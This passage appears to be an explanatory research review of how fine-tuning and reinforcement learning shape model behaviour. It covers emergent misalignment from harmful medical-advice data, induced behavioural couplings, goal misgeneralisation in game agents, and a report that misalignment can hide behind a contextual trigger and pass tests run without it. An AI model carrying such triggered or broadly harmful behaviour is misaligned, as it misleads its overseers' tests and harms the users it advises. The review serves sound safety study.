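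The medical data fit the rules "give harmful advice on medical questions" and "give harmful advice" equally well, because all the training examples are medical. The data contain thousands of examples of harmful advice and none in which the model withholds it.

### Why a general change is easier to learn

Simplicity bias would favour the rule without the condition, but a model may still be able to learn the narrower rule that includes it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this in follow-up work by adding a term to the loss that penalised the model for changing its replies to questions outside medicine. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. With this penalty, the model learned to give bad medical advice and behaved normally elsewhere, so gradient descent can reach the narrow solution.

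They then compared the two solutions. To measure efficiency, they rescaled the learned weight changes and compared the loss on the medical examples at each size. The general change reached a lower loss, even though the narrow change was meant to fit those examples. It also produced more bad advice on held-out medical questions. To measure stability, they perturbed both changes, and the general one was more robust.

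Surprisingly, a rule with an accurate condition fits its own cases worse, possibly because the loss penalises confident mistakes very heavily. Suppose the general model gives every harmful training reply a probability of 90%. Its average loss is 0.11. The narrow model gives 99% when it recognises a medical question, but it fails to recognise 5% of them and gives those replies only 1%. Its average loss is 0.24, although it does better on 95 questions out of 100. A question about jaw pain, which could be medical or dental, might go unrecognised.

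This explanation is plausible but unproven. Language models are good at recognising medical questions, and a model could avoid most of the loss by treating every doubtful case as medical. The comparison also somewhat favours the general solution, because the narrow one had to satisfy an extra objective, which usually lowers accuracy on the original one.

Another explanation is that "be harmful" is already an easy feature for the model to use. In its training text, people who give malicious advice on one subject, such as medicine, tend to be malicious in other ways too. Fine-tuning can then strengthen this existing pattern instead of building a new one that applies only to medicine.

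### How far the change spreads

The misalignment these models learn may not be fully general. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it fades as prompts become less like the training data. For each of 822 user prompts, they measured how far each model's internal activity before fine-tuning was from its average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful replies to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Models without the harmful fine-tuning showed almost no such pattern.

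The correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so it probably overstates how well distance predicts the reply to a single prompt. Some of the correlation may also come from how open-ended the prompts were. In three of the four datasets, prompts closer to the training examples were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to be harmful. The insecure-code data did not show this pattern, so open-endedness can't explain the whole result.

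The format of the examples also had a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as either requests for advice or programming tasks. Training on the programming tasks produced much less misalignment on ordinary questions, and changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. So when a model is trained on bad medical advice, its misalignment mostly spreads to other topics on which people ask for advice, which is narrower than the phrase "broadly misaligned" suggests.

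Models trained on different datasets did not always learn the same thing. Li and colleagues extracted the direction in internal activity associated with misalignment from one model and removed it from another. A model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction extracted from a model trained on insecure code increased it to 15.28%. If both models had learned the same general rule to be harmful, the second removal should also have reduced the rate.

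These findings are compatible with those of Soligo and colleagues. Dropping the condition "only on medical questions" can be easier for a model than learning it, while similarity to the training data still sets a soft limit on where the model applies what it learned. That limit is a poor substitute for a condition because similarity inside the model may not match the boundary the developer intends.

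### Behavioural couplings

Training on one behaviour can also bring out another that the examples never show. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such links. They wrote 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two behaviours, mixed them with ordinary web text and trained models to predict the combined text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one behaviour, such as the rubber-duck style.

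The other behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of replies to questions designed to elicit it, depending on the model and the character. It appeared in no replies after the documents alone or the fine-tuning alone. Hahm and colleagues call this a behavioural coupling. An ordinary test after the documents would not have revealed this coupling, although a prompt asking for the rubber-duck style also produced the hostility to friendships in 45% of replies.

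Couplings can also form a chain. When a second set of documents linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky, fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style made the model recommend whisky in 64% of replies. No single document mentioned both the duck style and whisky, so reading them one at a time would not have revealed the connection. Training the model to unlearn the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning prevented it from appearing, but this requires knowing which behaviour to look for.

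This gives some support to the idea that emergent misalignment strengthens patterns a model already has. If documents about one invented character can link two unrelated behaviours, the many texts about malicious people could link many harmful behaviours. Hahm and colleagues have not tested whether such links form in realistic pre-training data, where no two behaviours occur together so consistently.

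The couplings were also quite specific. Some models were fine-tuned on a substitute for the behaviour in the documents, such as an interest in chemistry or artificial intelligence instead of quantum mechanics. Across all three characters, the substitutes produced the linked behaviour in 0% to 10% of replies, compared with 49% to 93% for the original behaviour. Some of this specificity came from the instructions for writing the documents. For a character who loves owls and acacia trees, they specified that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree.

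### When models learn a condition cleanly

Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The resulting misalignment again spread to new topics, but it appeared only when the prompt contained the trigger.

The training data probably explain much of the difference. The trigger experiment included secure code without the trigger, so a model that ignored the condition would have made errors in training. The medical dataset had no examples that would have exposed this mistake. The KL penalty supplied the missing information by punishing changes outside medicine, and the documents about owls and acacias supplied it in words. A trigger is also much easier to detect than the boundary of a topic, and none of these experiments separates the effect of easier detection from the effect of the data.

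This suggests training the office assistant on requests that fall just outside the rule, such as authorised people asking for personal records and unauthorised people asking for harmless files, as well as on the emergencies. Examples of correct refusals alone would not determine which other requests the model would refuse.

A cleanly learned condition can also hide a problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues reported in 2026 that common countermeasures can leave a model with emergent misalignment that appears only when a contextual trigger is present. Such a model passes every test that doesn't include the trigger.

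## When can training by reward discover a new rule?

Suppose the office assistant already declines whenever an unauthorised person asks for personal records, and its developers want to teach it the exception for emergencies. They could give it examples of emergencies labelled "answer", or let it respond to emergencies as it does now and reward the correct response. A label gives the right answer whatever the assistant would have done, while a reward only scores the response it tried. If the assistant declines in every emergency, it always receives zero and is never rewarded for answering.

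If one of two possible actions always fails, a person could still infer that the other is correct. The usual algorithms for training language models by reward don't make this inference, and most tasks allow far more than two responses anyway.

*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) compared labels and rewards on invented problems in which a language model had to diagnose why another model's training had failed. In a pilot, training on 1,200 correct diagnoses brought the score to 0.785, while 15 steps of RL alone moved it only from 0.311 to 0.314. Fifteen steps are very few, so the pilot mostly shows how much faster labels work when someone can supply them. In the main experiment, 60 steps of RL after training on the labels added 0.22 points on similar problems, too little to distinguish from chance, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar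 ones. The model's remaining errors were mostly the same in every attempt, which Sagtani and Garg think left RL with little to learn from.

### How group-based training works

The algorithm in that experiment was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which learns only from differences between attempts at the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. One round of training goes like this:

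1. The model makes several attempts at one problem. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.
2. A program or a reward model scores each attempt, for example with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score. The result is the attempt's advantage. The original version also divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
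4. The algorithm changes the weights so that every token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage becomes less likely. A cap limits the size of each change, and an optional penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

If one of four attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. The model becomes more likely to repeat everything in the successful attempt, including any steps that had nothing to do with its success. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's mean as that estimate instead, which saves a lot of computation.

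If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, each reward equals the mean. Every advantage is then 0, so the rewards don't change the weights.

*DAPO* (2025) deals with this by discarding problems on which every attempt got the same reward and sampling more until the batch is full. But finding a group with both a success and a failure can take many attempts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number for a problem that the model solves with probability p:

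$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

This is 3 attempts when p is 50%, about 100 when p is 1%, and about 1,000 when p is 0.1%.

### The locked chest

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes a model needs before it learns a new action. They built a text game in which an agent has to get past obstacles, such as a locked chest, to leave a room. Two tools lie next to each obstacle, such as a key and a hammer next to the chest. The key usually opens the chest, but it jams 20% of the time. In 5% of games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. Every failed attempt produces the same word, "nothing", so the agent can't tell a jam from a changed lock.

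Bayes' rule gives the probability that the lock has changed after k failures of the key:

$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

The table shows this probability and, if the agent has time for only one more try, the chance that each tool works.

| Failures of the key | Probability that the lock has changed | Key works on the next try | Hammer works on the next try |
|---|---|---|---|
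| 0 | 5% | 76% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 57% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 87% |

The best rule is therefore to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer. In general, switching is better once the probability that the lock has changed exceeds about 44%.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player. The player switched with a probability equal to its belief, so it chose the hammer 57% of the time after two failures. The models copied this hedging almost exactly, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two.

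RL moved the models towards the better choice in both directions, although it could have made them keep using the key more often, since the key wins most games. After one failure, when the key is still the better bet, their use of the hammer fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, when the hammer is the better bet, it rose from 56% to 77%. For obstacles that changed in 30% of games, switching is already right after one failure, and the rate of switching at that point rose from 67% to 84%. The models won more often, although their choices no longer matched the probabilities. RL closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the starting models and perfect play.

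### All nine rules or none

In those games, the models already used the hammer fairly often before RL began. To make it rarer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in a second scripted player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. Across seven settings, the share of decisions after two failures in which the player switched to the hammer ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000 in the training games.

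The game had nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Of 210 RL runs, 138 did not learn to switch on any of the rules, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and 19 learned to switch on some. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say a run "takes off" if it learns more than half of the rules.

At the most favorable setting, 21 of 30 runs began to learn the rule. When the switch occurred in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and RL made the models worse. It kept rewarding the key and cut the small probability the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half.

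In the runs that took off, the model seems to have learned a general rule such as "after the usual tool fails, try the other one". In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that all the rules depend on one shared mechanism in the network, so success on one obstacle makes the model more likely to switch on all the others. They have not looked inside the models to check. The nine rules also have exactly the same form, so unrelated rules might well not take off together.

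### Counting successful groups

Which runs took off looked like chance at first, but one number predicted it well. A successful group is a set of attempts at one problem in which at least one attempt takes the new action and wins the reward. If a single attempt at problem i does this with probability $q_i$, a group of N attempts is successful with probability $1-(1-q_i)^N$. If the model works on each problem r times, the expected number of successful groups in the whole run is

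$$D = \sum_i r\left(1-(1-q_i)^N\right)$$

All of these quantities are available before RL starts. Across 400 runs, one in ten took off when the expected number of successful groups was about 10, half did when it was about 35, and nine in ten did when it was about 80.

The number of successful attempts was a worse predictor than the number of successful groups, because a second success in the same group adds little. Group size therefore matters, since the 102,400 attempts in each standard run can form 25,600 groups of 4 but only 400 groups of 256. The hammer can succeed only in the roughly 5% of problems where the lock has changed, which limits the number of successful groups however good the attempts are. The table gives the results at the setting where the switch was most frequent.

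| Attempts per group | Groups | Groups in which the hammer can win | Runs that took off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 1,280 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 320 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 80 | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 400 | 20 | 1 of 10 |

With groups of 256, the expected number of successful groups in a run would be at most 20, even if the model found the hammer every time it was needed. That is fewer than even odds would require.

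Smaller groups help little when successes are very rare. If an attempt succeeds 1% of the time where the hammer is needed, the formula gives about 50 successful groups with groups of 4 and 18 with groups of 256. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, the formula gives 5.1 and 4.5. At that rate, large groups hardly ever contain two successes, so splitting them adds few successful groups, and only more attempts would help.

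### More attempts and repeated problems

At the setting of 1 in 232, no run had learned the switch, but when Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues allowed four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it. Their formula gives 15.1, but they fitted it to all 400 runs that started from a base model, apparently including these 20, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Still, the earlier failures clearly came from too little training, not an inability to learn the rule.

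Repeating problems also helped. With groups of 256, going through the same 400 problems eight times raised the number of runs that took off from 1 of 10 to all 10. Each repetition gives the model another group, and so another chance to succeed. Repetition still helped with groups of 4 when the total number of groups was fixed: 6 of 10 runs took off when the model saw each problem once, and all 10 did when it saw each problem 32 times. This is probably because practice makes the model more likely to succeed on a repeated problem, while the count assumes the starting model's chances throughout. The models also got better at separate test problems, so they were not simply memorising.

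Restarting after a failure worked less well than continuing one long run. One long run took off for 9 of 10 random seeds. When the researchers split the same budget into eight short runs, each from the starting model, at least one run took off for only 3 of 10 seeds.

To apply the count to the emergency exception, suppose the assistant answers in 1% of emergencies and training uses groups of eight. About 7.7% of groups on emergencies would then be successful. Since only one request in 5,000 is a relevant emergency, getting 35 successful groups would take about 2.3 million randomly chosen requests. Developers who selected emergencies would need only about 450, plus enough ordinary requests to stop the assistant from answering everyone. A real assistant would almost certainly have a different threshold, but selecting emergencies would be 5,000 times more efficient at any threshold.

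The threshold of 35 successful groups varies with the training recipe, and runs with a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser needed two to three times as many. The count of successful groups beat the alternatives under all twelve changes to the recipe, but the fitted formula failed to predict thresholds for recipes outside the tested range. The experiment used a synthetic world with a 108-token language, and the largest model had 85 million weights. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wanted to repeat it with OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pre-trained language model, but that model won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so they could not run RL on it.

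### Does RL only sharpen what a model can already do?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches language models anything new or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RL only improves reliability, the trained model should have a higher pass@1 than the original, but the original should catch up when k is large enough.

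*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared reward-trained models with their originals in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9% with 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, a trained model solved almost none that its original had not also solved.

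A model can improve on average and still solve fewer problems. Suppose it solves problem X 20% of the time and problem Y 1% of the time, and RL raises X to 90% and lowers Y to 0%. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve X and would have a 92% chance of solving Y, while the trained model would never solve Y. The rare use of the hammer disappeared in much the same way in the unsuccessful runs.

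A model may reach a correct number through bad reasoning, so lucky guesses could inflate the original models' scores. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On one benchmark, the original model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems.

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger model. The distilled model did better than the original at every number of attempts tested. The worked solutions serve as labels, so they can include solutions the original model would never have tried. They limit their conclusion to current RL methods and suggest that larger-scale training or longer interaction with an environment might go further.

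*What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its evidence for sharpening "decisive". After RL, Qwen3-14B scored 2.1 points higher with one attempt per problem but solved fewer distinct problems with 64 attempts. But the test had only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models on mathematics solutions in several recognisable formats, so they could trace what RL amplified. RL quickly made the models settle on one format, usually the one in which they were most accurate. One model initially used one format for 62% of its answers and another for 28%, and it settled on the second, which was more accurate. But RL can also reinforce the worse of two working methods. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in pre-training, the model settled on that format instead and became less accurate.

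*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) formalises what the original model has to provide, which is called coverage. For each good response, Chen and colleagues divide its probability in the reference data by its probability under the model. A response with a probability of 50% in the data and 0.1% under the model has a ratio of 500, so the model covers it with a budget of 1,000 attempts but not with 100. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a model makes N attempts and the best is kept. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary".

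Coverage can also get worse during pre-training while the model gets better at predicting text on average, because a model can predict well on average and still give a few important responses very low probability. A better predictor of text is therefore not always a better starting point for RL.

### New strategies from familiar steps

Some evidence is hard to explain as sharpening. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model to rewrite strings of letters one step at a time, using rules such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then trained it with RL to reduce a long string to a single target letter. On harder problems, a solution that used only single steps was too long for the 256 tokens available.

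Before RL, the model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest level within 1,024 attempts, but none at the two hardest levels. After RL, it solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, replacing "bae" directly with "a" in the example above. These shortcuts became common only after thousands of training steps, and the model then used them repeatedly on new problems.

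The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so the model could have earned it with invalid rewrites. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step and found that it mostly did not. A simpler method, which fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts, produced many more invalid steps. GRPO also trains on the failed attempts. If four of eight attempts succeed and the same useless step appears in three successes and three failures, its positive and negative advantages cancel, so GRPO does not reinforce it, whereas the simpler method reinforces it in all three successes.

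These results are consistent with the count of successful groups. RL training used only the three easier levels, where the original model sometimes succeeded. The shortcuts probably became established on those levels before they made the hardest problems solvable. Models learned shortcuts readily only if they had practised reducing strings several times in a row during pre-training. Models that had practised about the same number of reductions, but scattered among other steps, did much worse.

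Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained language model, on simplifying logical circuits. They first taught it single steps with labelled examples, then trained it with RL. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty within 16 attempts. Before RL, it rarely solved any of these within 1,024 attempts. The RL-trained model also correctly simplified "X or (Y XOR Y)" to "X" in 7 of 9 circuits, although no training problem had required this. Y XOR Y is always false, and the shortcuts the model had learned also removed parts with a constant value.

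Evidence from agents that search for information is more mixed. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better with two attempts after RL than its original model did with sixteen. But sixteen attempts are too few to rule out sharpening, since the original models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed more to catch up. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) allowed 64 attempts. Its agent trained with an extra reward for unusual searches gained four problems that the original model could not solve and lost three that it could. The version trained without the extra reward gained more.

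*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that RL creates abilities only when something else, such as search or interaction with an environment, changes which solutions the model can reach. The experiment with strings suggests that the conditions are somewhat broader, since success on easier problems was enough to make harder ones learnable, even though the model had no tools and received no new information about the rules. Before using RL to teach a new safety rule, it is therefore important to know whether the model ever follows the rule, at least in easy cases. If it never does, a few labelled examples would probably help more than more RL.

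### Rules that depend on a hidden state

The agent never directly observes whether the chest's lock has changed, so it has to infer this hidden state from earlier events. Office rules can also depend on hidden states, such as whether a requester proved their identity earlier in a long conversation. In the chest game, the models had already learned from the scripted games to track failures, so RL only had to change what they did next, which is much easier than teaching them to track a state using rewards alone.

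Allchin (2026) studied this question in *When Does Reward Teach State?* using finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read symbols. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. At each step, there is a 50% chance that the agent chooses the symbol. Otherwise, the environment picks one at random. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the final number of 1s is even.

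Only the last symbol matters for good play. The agent always wins if it picks that symbol and knows the current parity, and it wins half the time if the environment picks it. The best possible success rate is therefore 75%. Random play wins 50% of the time, or 0.67 of the best possible rate. Rewards provide little information about earlier choices, because a single random symbol afterwards makes odd and even equally likely again.

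Allchin measured reward and also tested whether a simple classifier could read the current state from the network's internal activity. A recurrent network trained on labels tracked the state perfectly, so the network was able to represent it. Trained instead with a weak RL algorithm, the same network scored 0.66 on parity, no better than random play, and the classifier performed at chance. Five times as much training did not improve either result. PPO, a stronger algorithm, reached about 0.80 and learned the state only partly.

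A task with the same number of states can be far easier. If the reward depends only on whether the last symbol is 0, PPO reached 0.97, although those runs also had twice as many episodes. Each new symbol makes all the earlier ones irrelevant, so the agent doesn't need to remember them. In parity, no symbol ever does this. Allchin calls machines like the parity one permutation automata, because no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state. He then tested 153 randomly generated automata:

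| Type | State not learned | State learned, but poor control | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation (103) | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other (50) | 20 | 13 | 17 |

"Not learned" means the classifier achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. The permutation property is therefore a useful warning before training, but its absence does not guarantee success.

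You can't tell from a low reward which kind of failure occurred. On one task, the classifier could read the state well, but the agent earned only 0.41 of the best possible reward. An agent can also earn a high reward without tracking the state, which leaves it unclear what goal the agent has learned, but this was rare. Agents earned a reward of 0.85 or more on only 2 of the 106 automata whose state they did not learn.

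Making the state easier to observe helped agents a lot. On a counting task with five states, an extra symbol that revealed the state 10% of the time was enough for the agent to reach 90% of the best reward. On parity, rewarding each move that improved the agent's position also helped it learn the state, but developers can only do this if they know the state themselves.

Allchin's automata are small, and most of the agents were recurrent networks with about 63,000 weights. His trials with language models were preliminary, and he didn't let the models write out their reasoning, although doing so might well have helped them keep count. The results don't suggest that most office rules are this hard to learn. PPO solved another of his tasks, in which the agent had to obtain a credential, remember it over a long stretch and then submit it. He also derived automata from the records of seven real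 processes, including loan applications and building permits. None of the seven was a permutation automaton, and the agents learned them all. But the classifier did no better than chance on a 20-state permutation automaton for checking product barcodes.

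## What goal does a rewarded agent acquire when the target combines several features?

Suppose an agent earns a reward each time it reaches a red cross in a maze that contains no other objects. After training, it might head for anything red, for any cross, or only for red crosses. All three goals earn the same reward in training, so we can't tell from the reward which one the agent has acquired. "Goal" here means whatever the agent reliably heads for, whether or not it has wishes or intentions.

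Researchers tell these goals apart by putting the trained agent in a maze with two new objects and recording which one it reaches first.

| Objects in the maze | Agent that seeks red things | Agent that seeks crosses | Agent that seeks only red crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring, blue cross | Red ring | Blue cross | Neither |
| Red ring, blue diamond | Red ring | Neither | Neither |
| Blue cross, blue ring | Neither | Blue cross | Neither |

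Real agents rarely have preferences this clear-cut. An agent might prefer a blue cross to a red ring but also a red ring to a blue ring, so both color and shape affect its choice, and shape matters more. Agents also bump into objects on the way to somewhere else, so researchers repeat each test many times.

### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation acts competently but pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but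 it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Different parts of one agent can learn different goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with PPO, which uses a critic, a network that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, leaving the place its critic rated highest.

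The number of coins collected is a poor measure of whether an agent seeks coins. In a later test on the same game, *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that an ordinary trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels with random coin positions. A program that just kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.5%.

In CoinRun, the agent confused an object with a position. Langosco and colleagues also tested two features of the same object, colour and shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it seemed to have learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

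### A different random seed

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the agent might have chosen the gem simply because it could see the gem more often. The game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore redrew both objects in pure colours, simplified the mazes, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

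The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. Their training differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the mazes. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many chose the line, while others chose the gem. So changing only the seed could switch an agent's apparent preference from colour to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of this to the way computers store colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green, so a network can detect a yellow line through either channel. If it relies on green, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line it was trained on. If it relies on red, a green line may be hard to detect, and the yellow gem is the closest match. Both channels work equally well in training, so which one a network uses is arbitrary.

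To test this, they offered agents a red line and a green line on a black background. The agents' choices between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between a yellow gem and a red line. That is a substantial share, but other causes could explain the rest. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

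Only one of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A developer who trains a single agent can't tell whether its behaviour is typical of the training method. The developer's description of the target may also omit features the network uses. In this case, it would mention "yellow" and "line" but not "bright in the green channel".

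### Measuring preferences across many agents

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is a much broader study of how an agent's whole training history shapes what it seeks. The agents moved through small mazes and received images of the maze as input. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, every other step subtracted 0.1, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps.

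Each goal had one of three colors (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus sign or ring), which made 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal. They then trained a separate copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training. The main analysis covers all 108 agents.

The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. Nothing in training determined what an agent should do with two unfamiliar objects, so it could have behaved erratically.

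Brown and Young checked whether each agent's preferences were consistent. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. They gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The difference between two scores gives the probability that the agent will choose one object over the other, which works well only if the agent's preferences are consistent. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the predicted pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly identified which object the agent would reach more often. This figure also covers 190 further agents that trained with an extra, unrewarded object in the maze.

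### Red crosses and red diamonds

The goal the agent acquires depends on the target's shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Both targets combined a colour with a shape, and both agents earned their reward in the same way, so the logical form of the target didn't determine which feature the agent preferred.

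Across all the agents trained in a single stage, shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence of any feature. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black, and agents trained on black goals mostly learned the shape.

This is the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found. Brown and Young point to earlier evidence that convolutional networks, the standard type for images, favour shape, but Langosco's agents used a convolutional network too. The two studies differed in image resolution, objects and network details, and any of these could explain the reversal. Neither study shows that agents generally learn colour or generally learn shape.

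### Early goals persist

An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds, and also came to value crosses. The second-stage mazes contained no blue objects or diamonds, so that stage neither rewarded nor penalised the earlier preferences. The same pattern held across the two-stage agents.

The result was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red even more after the second stage, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It could already earn the reward by heading for red, so the second stage did little to teach it the shape. This resembles gradient starvation, in which learning one feature removes the errors that would have taught the network another. Psychologists have long known a similar effect in animals,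 called blocking.

The order of the stages matters when goals share a feature. Crosses often had much more influence when they came in the first goal than in the second. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its sequence of goals alone. Their model, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. These numbers determine a value for each feature, and an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values. The higher this sum, the more likely the agent is to reach the object before time runs out. The model simulates training by repeatedly adjusting the ten numbers to make the agent more likely to reach its goal.

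If a stage of training on goal g continues until the simulated values settle, the value v of any object or feature x changes by

$$\Delta v(x) = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v(g)\right)\frac{s(x,g)}{s(g,g)}$$

Here v(g) is the goal's value before the stage begins, and 1/τ is the value at which it levels off, about 1.43 in the fitted model. The similarity s(x, g) measures how much training on g carries over to x. When it is negative, training on g makes the agent value x less.

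The part in brackets explains why a shared feature inhibits learning of a new one. If the agent already values red, the value of a red cross starts closer to 1.43, so there is less left to learn. The fraction explains persistence, since a feature with almost no similarity to the new goal keeps its old value. The table shows the formula's results with the fitted similarities if all values start at zero.

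| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

In the last two rows, the agent has trained on the same two goals, but it values crosses more than twice as much when it trained on the red cross first. The fitted model starts from values below zero and simulates a fixed number of steps, so its predictions differ from these numbers.

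The model fits the data well for its size, with 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents. The average KL divergence between its predictions and the agents' behaviour was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a predictor that gave every outcome the same probability. In 87.7% of cases, it correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often, or 79.0% when Brown and Young ignored episodes that ended at neither object. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict those with two, the divergence was 0.185, about half that of the uniform predictor.

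A version that used only the last goal did much worse (0.204), so the whole history clearly matters. But a version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.153, almost as good as the full model. Either order has a small effect overall or the model doesn't describe that effect properly.

The model only adds up the values of separate features, so it also has trouble with an agent that specifically seeks red crosses. When Brown and Young chose the feature values for each agent directly, the lowest divergence any such sum could reach was 0.125. Giving every object its own value reduced it to 0.092. Some of that improvement may come from having more than twice as many numbers to adjust, but some agents may well value particular combinations of features more than the sum of the features' separate values.

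A larger worry is that each agent trained with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that some of the 108 agents would have had different preferences with another seed. The averages over many agents are more reliable than the individual cases, including the red cross and the red diamond.

### Selecting among behaviours a model already has

Brown and Young assume in their model that training gradually changes how much an agent values each feature. RL could also work by selection. An agent may already be capable of several complete patterns of behaviour, called policies, and training may only change how often it uses each one.

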